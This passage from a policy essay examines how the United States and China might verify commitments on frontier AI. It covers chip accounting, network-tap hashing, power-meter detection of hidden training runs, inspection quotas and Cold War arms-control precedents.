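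Neither government would want to do this on the other's computers. They would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak the model or fake the result, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Even without cheating, results can differ slightly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that handles these differences when checkers recompute a model's answers.

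In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make the log harder to fake. Devices on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data passing through. The foreign government would receive only the hashes. Later it could choose some at random, and the operator would have to submit the original data to a secure facility, where computers would check it against the hashes and the declared work. If the operator had changed the data, the hashes would not match.

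Inspectors would not have to check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much data the site handles. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it difficult to send the results of a secret job out of the data centre over the cables, but it would not stop an operator from running the job inside.

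Inspectors could also use confidential computing, a feature of some chips that keeps a program and its data encrypted and uses a secret key to sign a statement of what the chip is running. An inspector who checks the signature can confirm that an approved model is running without seeing its weights. But the inspector has to trust the chip's designer and whoever manages the keys, which would be awkward for Chinese officials checking a declaration made with American chips. According to the AViD summary, the feature also gives limited protection against physical attacks and does not yet suit large-scale training or the largest models.

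An alternative is to put a separate secure processor next to each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. A cruder method, which doesn't involve looking at the work, is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the connections between groups, leaving enough capacity to send answers to users but too little to train a large model efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, along with physical access to check that nobody had added a cable.

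### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, then arranged these methods in six layers. Each layer, if complete, should show whether the declared work happened as described, whether the models and data comply with the rules, whether all use of known data centres is accounted for, and whether there are hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

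| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | The most detailed view of their use | Each side has to trust the suppliers; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
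| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total activity, and inspectors re-run samples of the declared work | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Inspectors probably need separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Simple and nearly ready to use | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
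| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | A state can do it alone | Third parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a government that falsified power meter readings would still have to stop its engineers from talking. They are unlikely to work equally well everywhere, because whistleblowers and interviews will probably reveal more in a country where employees can safely talk to foreigners. The government of such a country might not accept whistleblowing and interviews elsewhere as a fair exchange for access to its own companies.

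A cheating government would also look for the weakest of the four answers. Perfect records from every known data centre are little help if the government has a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites are the part of the problem most likely to become unmanageable as developers need fewer chips. They cannot rule out that a determined state could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and the company in the 29-day example needed only 10,000.

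### Trials with power meters

Researchers made the clearest practical progress in 2026 with analogue sensors. An operator can falsify what its own software reports about a chip, but it has less control over a meter that someone else has clamped to the power cable.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the current to one Nvidia H200 chip while it trained models, ran them or did other work. Their program identified the type of work correctly 97% of the time, even with models that were new to it. It could recognise training partly from the brief drop in power when the chip updates the model's weights, a step not involved in running a model.

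They then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. Without earlier examples of the disguise being tested, the program still detected at least 99% of cases for three of them, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so cheating would have been expensive even if it went undetected.

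Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a different method on a single H200. Instead of learning what cheating looks like, the monitor learned what the declared work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. In a test published on 24 November, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour, so a real system would need some way of combining the signals. (A rate based on one alarm is of course very uncertain.)

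The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If inspectors accidentally leave out a permitted activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so they can see that something is wrong. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training. Inspectors can run a known training job to check that the alarm works, though this will not expose every corrupted recording. The joint nuclear tests of 1988 served a similar purpose for seismic instruments.

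*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers using a single power meter for a whole data centre, which would be less laborious than metering every chip. About once a second during training, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. A program can follow this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the program caught at least 87% of runs when it observed them for a whole day. In small experiments, an operator using that disguise needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried the program on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

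Two companies are building larger test systems, though these are still far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from summer 2026, says that the engineering firm is making a pilot system to recompute work from a rack of H200s with network taps. It also describes a test site at Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures.

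### What works now, and what would take years

Governments could eventually verify rules on large AI projects, according to both the Oxford report and Scher and Thiergart. The two sources differ on what is possible now, mostly because they address different questions.

| | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Harack and colleagues, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible now | Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Pooling resources for a common project; with political limits, sharing chips or knowledge of risks |
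| Needs development | Secure add-on processors, trusted data centres and most other methods | Verification hardware in data centres, and one data centre that both sides trust |
| Time | Under two years to design and test one add-on processor; years for most methods | A few years of serious effort for rules on data centres |
| Hard even then | Well-disguised or widely distributed training | Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons |

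The Oxford report classes rules on the computations inside data centres as impossible to verify today but possible after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the short term because they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. These views can both be right, because two governments could start counting each other's chips next month if they wanted to, but could not yet prove what all those chips were doing.

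These estimates describe an amount of work rather than a date. Scher and Thiergart estimated that an add-on processor would take two years. That time had passed by November 2026, but no government had paid for the urgent programme they had in mind. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither chips that meter their own use nor cryptographic proofs that a training run had followed the rules were yet good enough for regulators. The AViD summary reports faster cryptographic proofs for a finished model's answers. Such proofs used to take far longer to compute than the answers themselves. Other groups at the workshop were still discussing how to extend them to training.

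The Oxford report's ratings also bear on the American and Chinese agreements of 2026. The report rates systems that automatically detect and respond to an AI emergency as unverifiable today, though they might be verifiable in five years. The incident channel avoids this problem because officials would send the warnings themselves. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is harder to check, since according to the report, verification of AI-enabled weapons will probably still be limited even after five years.

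### Three inspections among sixty sites

Suppose a country declares 60 large data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, and another government may inspect three of them a year, the Stockholm quota. If it chooses at random, the chance that it visits the right one is

3 ÷ 60 = 5%

This assumes that the inspectors recognise the violation when they get there. If they recognise it only four times in five, the chance falls to 4%. Even with perfect inspectors and a new random choice each year, the chance over five years is only 23%.

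In the earlier example of a government that would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 if others found out, a one-in-four chance of discovery was enough to deter it. Reaching that chance with random visits would take 15 inspections a year. If remote monitoring could narrow the list to 12 suspicious sites, three inspections would be enough, and with a list of six, three inspections would give a one-in-two chance. This assumes the violator is on the list. If monitoring puts it there only 80% of the time, the one-in-two chance falls to 40%.

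Satellites could help to make the list by showing which sites had grown, and an informant might name a site directly. Power meters could provide more specific warnings. But if each meter had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, the rate in the simulations of whole data centres, meters at 60 sites would raise about 22 false alarms a year. The inspecting government would need other evidence to decide which alarms justified one of its three visits.

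Inspections of records differ from site visits because a computer can check thousands of records without anyone travelling. The 3,200 random checks that Cankaya and colleagues describe would be far more effective than three random visits, but they depend on devices that the host has already allowed inspectors to install. Without such devices, a government relying on visits would have to ask for a much higher quota than the CSCE states accepted.

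### What a count of training compute would miss

Models can become more dangerous without larger training runs, because developers find better algorithms, refine finished models with additional training, and use more computing time for each answer. A model trained at a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will therefore be more capable each year, and governments that want to keep the same level of safety will have to lower the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that lowering it brings in more sites and makes each of them harder to find. If a run that now needs 10,000 H100s could one day use 1,000, inspectors would have to look for it among somewhere between 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide.

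*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an agreement to pause frontier AI. If the countries keep adding chips during the pause, a government that breaks the agreement can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, and the others have less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides for only 18.9 months. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism suggests that an agreement on training runs would last longer if it also covered the growth of computing power.

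The count misses copied models, because someone who steals a model's weights or downloads published weights does not need to repeat the training run. AISI found that two recent open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that continues, notice of a training run would give other governments a few months to prepare before a similar model was available to anyone with enough chips to run it.

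Smuggled chips undermine the national totals on which all the accounting depends. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that about a million frontier AI chips remain unaccounted for, even after excluding those whose owners researchers could probably trace. Most may belong to ordinary companies, but a million is a hundred times as many as the company in the 29-day example had. Tracking new chips is easier than finding those that have already disappeared, because only a handful of firms make the most advanced chips and their essential parts.

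Verification can also reveal too much. An inspector who saw a developer's code might learn how to build a better model, and one who learned where the weights were stored might help someone steal them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, detecting cheating may require more access than the host can safely allow. Even a power meter can be used to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and weights.

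The 2026 trials suggest that a slower meter may be good enough. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million measurements a second, but their program worked almost as well with 256 times fewer. In the simulations of whole data centres, two measurements a second were enough. A meter that slow can detect the rhythm of training while revealing much less about the model, which makes it easier for a host to accept.

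## Whether AI commitments among rivals can follow the same path

In late 2026 the United States and China met some of the conditions that had helped European governments agree on inspection, most of them only partly.

| Condition | Weight in Europe | United States and China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A standing forum | Helpful | Partial: a dialogue without a published mandate |
| Something to trade | Unproven | Present: tariffs and chips, though neither side has offered them in return for access |
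| A shared fear | Not enough by itself | Partial: both fear accidents and misuse, but they see the danger in different places |
| Countable objects | Helpful | Partial: chips and large data centres, but not software |
| Independent monitoring | Helpful | Partial: satellites can find large sites but not show what the chips are doing |
| Allied unity | Helpful | Absent |
| Neutral brokers | Helpful | Absent |
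| Leaders able to overrule their security services | Necessary | Partial: probably able, so far unwilling |

Confidence-building in Europe also required access that could reveal a serious violation without exposing the host to unacceptable harm, a condition the table leaves out. Rivals have not yet tried such access with AI, so there are arguments about it but no practical experience to test them against.

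The United States and China have a forum for discussing AI, but it is hardly a standing one. The Final Act committed the CSCE states to follow-up meetings, and from 1983 their negotiators had an agreed mandate. By contrast, Washington and Beijing have published neither a mandate for their AI dialogue nor a schedule beyond November. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, hoped the November round would produce a "structured ongoing dialogue".

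The United States and China have plenty to bargain with. Each has proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of the other's goods, according to AsiaOne, and China objects to American chip controls. But according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" to American officials on 6 November about recent trade restrictions. Ten days later the United States tightened the chip rules again. A deal in which the United States eases chip controls and China accepts inspection looks unlikely. That may matter less than it seems, because East–West trade was losing importance when Soviet leaders accepted inspection.

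The American and Chinese governments both have real fears about AI, but not quite the same ones. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that a rogue AI could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power, and that the party probably expects such a model to come from a hurried American laboratory rather than a Chinese one. Trump agreed to the AI incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both Cold War superpowers already feared surprise attack in 1955, but it took another thirty-one years to get inspectors into the Soviet Union.

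Independent monitoring is unequal as well as incomplete. Most leading Chinese models are open, so American officials can download and test them after release, but Chinese officials cannot do the same with closed American models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, according to the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that when Chinese researchers say they need access to judge a model's safety, people in Washington tend to interpret this as a request for American technology.

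NATO submitted a single draft a week after the Stockholm conference opened. The United States and its allies have no such draft on AI, and in November France and Canada signed the Paris Call without the United States. Nor has any country taken on the work that the neutral states did in the 1970s. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggests that Chinese and American scientists meet in third countries, where they could speak without worrying about future travel or their employers' reputations. This proposal calls for a host, but the neutral delegations at the CSCE also wrote compromises.

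Xi and Trump could probably overrule their generals and intelligence chiefs, as Gorbachev overruled Marshal Akhromeyev, but their negotiators could not. Asia Society explains that China's ministries of foreign affairs and commerce have no authority over the armed forces, the security services or the economic planners, so much depends on who can persuade Xi. In Washington, the National Security Agency will insist on a major role in judging new models. Neither president has yet used his authority to show the other country's experts anything secret.

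### First steps that supporters propose

Supporters of the European path want to start with steps less intrusive than foreign inspections of laboratories. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued that all countries have an interest in preventing unintended war. They were writing about military uses of AI, such as autonomous ships and aircraft. Shoker and colleagues extended the idea to frontier models in 2023. They think confidence-building measures (CBMs) suit a fast-moving technology because governments can adopt them without a treaty, change or drop them easily, and build on them if they work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control and recommends CBMs for military research in the meantime.

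Ioana Puscas of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) adds that CBMs can help governments agree on what their terms mean. In 2013 the OSCE states acknowledged that a lack of agreed terms could cause misunderstandings about cyber risks and decided to exchange lists of their national terms voluntarily. The United States and China, which do not yet agree whether to call the subject "AI", could use a similar exchange.

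| Proposal | First steps | Where they should lead |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Openness about how armed forces test AI; shared civilian research on safety; rules for encounters between autonomous ships and aircraft | Perhaps a code of conduct, and limits on AI in nuclear forces |
| Shoker and colleagues, 2023 | Hotlines, incident reports, published descriptions of models, watermarks, joint tests and crisis exercises, shared test results | Formal rules, if the early steps succeed |
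| Puscas | Agreed terms and jointly developed procedures | Disputed: some states also want a treaty, while others consider CBMs a goal in themselves |
| MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026 | Regular exchanges between technical officials on a short list of risks | No negotiated limits; red lines perhaps later, once there is some trust |
| Asia Society, 2026 | Links between testing bodies under political supervision, starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse | A flexible set of arrangements, after at least one to two years |
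| Xiao, September 2026 | Emergency contacts in each government; voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyberattacks; a joint technical group | More permanent crisis channels |
| Center for American Progress, September 2026 | A "red phone"; a definition of a genuine security threat; a working group; open publication of research on controlling AI; a statement by both presidents | Steps to slow down the frontier |

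The governments adopted one of these ideas, the warning line, within weeks of the last two proposals. The others are still proposals, and their supporters disagree about how much to ask for.

The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to ask China directly whether it would discuss slowing AI development. It was encouraged by a post from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted the two countries to distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The think tank admits that a government can always find a way to reject a definition. But on 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

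MacCarthy and Schonander think any bargaining is a mistake. They say each government should adopt good safety practices for its own reasons and tell the other about them, without requiring a concession in return. They cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, for which officials had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement.

This approach works where both governments already want the same thing, such as stopping a model from escaping during a test. It helps little where one would prefer to cheat, because parallel practices, unlike the Stockholm notices, carry no penalty for stopping. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a middle course from the Cold War called graduated reciprocation, in which one side makes a small concession on its own and goes further only if the other responds. Avoiding new sanctions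 just before a round of talks, as Xiao advises, would be one such concession, but the United States did the opposite in November.

### Private firms and invisible software

Critics object that the governments do not own most of what they would be promising to open. McNamara points out that states kept tight control of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. A president cannot admit foreign visitors to a company's laboratory without the company's consent or a law requiring it to let them in.

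Cold War negotiators faced a smaller version of this problem. Soviet monitors spent thirteen years at the gate of a plant in Utah that belonged to a private company, Hercules, when they arrived. But Hercules made rocket motors for the American government and could hardly refuse it, while AI companies have many other customers and could refuse more easily. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that AI laboratories should help design the measures, along with academics and civil society. The companies know what an outsider could usefully check, but they would also have an incentive to keep the checks light, so governments would still need to back the measures with laws like the EU's AI Act.

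Software is also harder to count than tanks. Horowitz and Scharre point out that other countries can see what an autonomous system does, even though they cannot read its programming from outside. A naval officer could tell whether a drone ship was keeping its distance without knowing its code. Horowitz and Scharre therefore propose an agreement modelled on Incidents at Sea. The precedent between the United States and China is not very encouraging. The two countries signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued.

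Rivals can't observe a frontier model the way a ship's crew can observe another ship. The model may run inside a company's network for months, and if it attacks someone, the victim may not know whose model it was. James Andrew Lewis, an analyst who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI. "The short answer is no," he said, according to China Daily. He cited the lack of data and the two countries' different views of the risks, and said he would rather work on standards and principles.

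Lewis's objection applies more to limits than to notification. Two governments can tell each other about large training runs without agreeing on how to measure what a model can do. For this reason, Daley defends training compute as a workable warning sign for now. A large run needs chips, power and coordination, so it leaves evidence before the model is finished. He accepts that another measure will eventually have to replace compute.

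### What inspectors would take home

The objection about secrets is more serious for AI than it was for troop exercises, because Sweden could not copy a Soviet division by inspecting it, but a rival might well copy an AI laboratory's methods.

Daley describes how this problem can reinforce itself. Even routine records of when chips were busy or broken can show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Better AI tools extract more from these records, including those the inspecting state stored years earlier, so a cautious host releases less. The other government then becomes less sure that the host is complying and asks for more access, while domestic opponents of the agreement cite every remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it. Improved monitoring technology could thus make an agreement harder to reach.

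Daley's remedy is to design each instrument so that it reveals little beyond the answer to the agreed question, and so that the host can check what it collected and who kept the data. He calls this filterability. American officials developed a missile sensor for the INF Treaty on the same principle. Daley himself says it is still a conjecture that anyone can do this for a data centre, against a state's intelligence service.

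Test results are less sensitive than training records because, as Shoker and colleagues argue, the results show what a model can do without revealing much about how the developer built it. Safety research is a harder case. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) worries that sharing it might help an adversary make its military systems more reliable, and so more effective. He would like to share methods that improve safety without improving capability, but says it is technically unclear how that would work.

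Others think the risk is worth taking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so all states have a reason to share solutions. The Center for American Progress would consider publishing American research on controlling AI even if China published nothing in return, since Chinese developers might then build safer models. Publishing is reasonable for methods that keep a model from escaping a test, but riskier for methods that make a model follow instructions better, because an army would want those too.

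### How much a lead is worth

Daley proposes advance warning of large training runs, but he thinks this is attractive only if neither side expects a temporary advantage to last. If a small lead in AI could become permanent dominance, the leader would have no reason to help its rival track its progress. A laggard would welcome the warnings in any case, but the leader would give up the element of surprise.

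The American lead over China is fairly small. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. China Daily reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 per cent behind on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. These figures probably understate the gap somewhat, because scores bunch together near the top of a test and the comparison leaves out unreleased models.

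A narrow gap makes permanent dominance look less likely and warnings more useful to both sides. But Bessent and Trump still talk as if almost anything would be justified to protect the lead, and their belief is what counts. A seven-month lead may also come to matter more than it used to if AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, because whichever country starts first could pull away before the other catches up. Nobody knows whether that will happen, and each government could use the uncertainty as a reason to keep its options open.

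### Experts without authority

Asia Society finds that the officials in both capitals who understand frontier models have little power to make decisions, while the decision-makers do not understand the models well enough. It calls this practical obstacle the expertise–authority gap.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience testing frontier models, but it cannot order companies to do anything. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Bessent has the president's authority to lead the talks, but only a small staff working on AI. The Energy Department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, but it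 has no clear role in the talks.

CAISI has no real Chinese counterpart. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of universities and institutes, and although some of them test models, the network itself does not. American officials have had little serious contact with its members. Asia Society concludes that without stronger institutions, an endorsement by the two leaders "produces a channel, not a process".

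The two think tanks disagree about what went wrong in Geneva in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats, while Asia Society says generalists ran the channel on both sides. Both think tanks recommend sending senior officials and technical specialists together.

Governments can build inspection capacity quickly once they have decided to use it. The United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, and American teams were inspecting Soviet bases by July. That agency could recruit officers who were already familiar with missiles. An AI inspectorate would probably take longer because it would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Still, weak agencies explain slow progress better than they explain the refusal to grant access.

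### Eleven years at 3.6 months a doubling

Eleven years passed between the Helsinki Final Act and the Stockholm Document. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. At that rate the horizon after *t* months would be

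2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

times as long as at the start, or about ten times as long after a year. The table applies this to some Cold War intervals.

| Interval | Length | Growth in time horizons at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the Politburo's decision on inspection to the Stockholm Document | Under 7 weeks | 1.3 times |
| From the Cuban missile crisis to the hotline agreement | 8 months | About 5 times |
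| The CFE negotiations | 20 months | Nearly 50 times |
| The Stockholm conference | 32 months | Nearly 500 times |
| From Helsinki to Stockholm | 11 years | 37 doublings, too many for a meaningful figure |

The public models of November 2026 could handle tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours. At the same pace of growth, two more years would bring that to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of one person's work. The trend may slow down, and a time horizon does not measure danger. Still, if negotiators took as long as those at Stockholm, their rules would cover models that were no longer in use.

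But most of the eleven years was spent waiting. According to Mutz, the delegates at Stockholm settled most of the substance in the last two months. Negotiating a text on AI might also take weeks once both leaders wanted an agreement, if officials had already prepared drafts and definitions. Developing ways to verify what data centres compute would take five years by the Oxford estimate. That work is harder to speed up, although a well-funded programme might manage it.

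Some rules would also stay useful longer than others. A duty to report any model that breaks into outside systems makes sense however capable models become, but a duty to announce training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would need frequent revision. If every change required consensus, as with the Vienna Document, the rule could be out of date within a year. Negotiators could let technical officials adjust the thresholds every few months, but each adjustment could start a dispute.

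### Taking the steps out of order

Cold War states took some of these steps out of the expected order. The CSCE states accepted inspection four years before they agreed to exchange data on their forces, and the superpowers measured each other's nuclear explosions before finishing the rules for verifying the test treaties.

The nuclear experiments are the most useful precedent for AI because they let specialists find out what worked before diplomats committed themselves. Daley also cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI needs similar testing in short cycles that the participants can revise, perhaps starting with unofficial or parallel national exercises. For example, Chinese and American engineers could try to hide a training run from a power meter in a test centre that contained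 no secrets.

*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the two governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models are. The locations would be easier to disclose, since satellites can find most of the largest sites anyway. The paper argues for starting now because some developments would be difficult or impossible to reverse, so governments might later want to restrain AI but be unable to.

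Notice is the one step that would be hard to skip. Inspectors of military exercises under the Stockholm agreement nearly always had a written announcement to compare with what they saw. Without any declaration of a data centre's chips or work, inspectors could describe the building but could not tell whether anyone had broken a promise. Governments could still adopt strict notice and inspection together, as the CSCE states in effect did at Stockholm.

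### What could take the place of 1986

The record suggests that accidents and near misses lead governments to set up communication channels much more readily than to accept inspections, so an accident may not be a good substitute for Gorbachev's change of policy. Within months of the Cuban missile crisis, and again after the Hugging Face break-in, governments agreed on a communications line but not on inspections. Hotta also does not think the Chernobyl disaster was decisive at Stockholm.

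A worse accident could do more to bring the United States and China together, or it could push them apart. If an American model shut down a Chinese power grid, Chinese leaders would want to see inside the laboratory responsible, and American leaders would have new reasons to keep them out. An accident might help more if it made politicians distrust their own companies' secrecy, as the Politburo had come to distrust the secrecy of its generals. After the Hugging Face break-in, attorneys general in several American states opened investigations into OpenAI, according to the Center for American Progress. But politicians who distrust a company's secrecy may send in their own inspectors first and see no need for foreign ones.

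A change of leader could help or hinder these commitments. Gorbachev took seventeen months to reach his decision, and the arrival of a new American president in 2025 ended the Geneva dialogue. A successor to Trump or Xi would also have to judge the secrets differently. Soviet secrecy mostly hid weakness, whereas American officials believe that theirs protects a lead. If Chinese models catch up, that belief will be harder to hold, and officials may think they have less to lose by granting access.

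New technology could also make AI verification less dependent on a change of mind like the Politburo's in 1986. Sending four inspectors with binoculars required no new technology, so only the Soviet leaders' view of the risk had to change. An instrument that detected undeclared AI training and revealed almost nothing else would make inspection less risky, whoever was in power. The two governments would still have to let each other install it.
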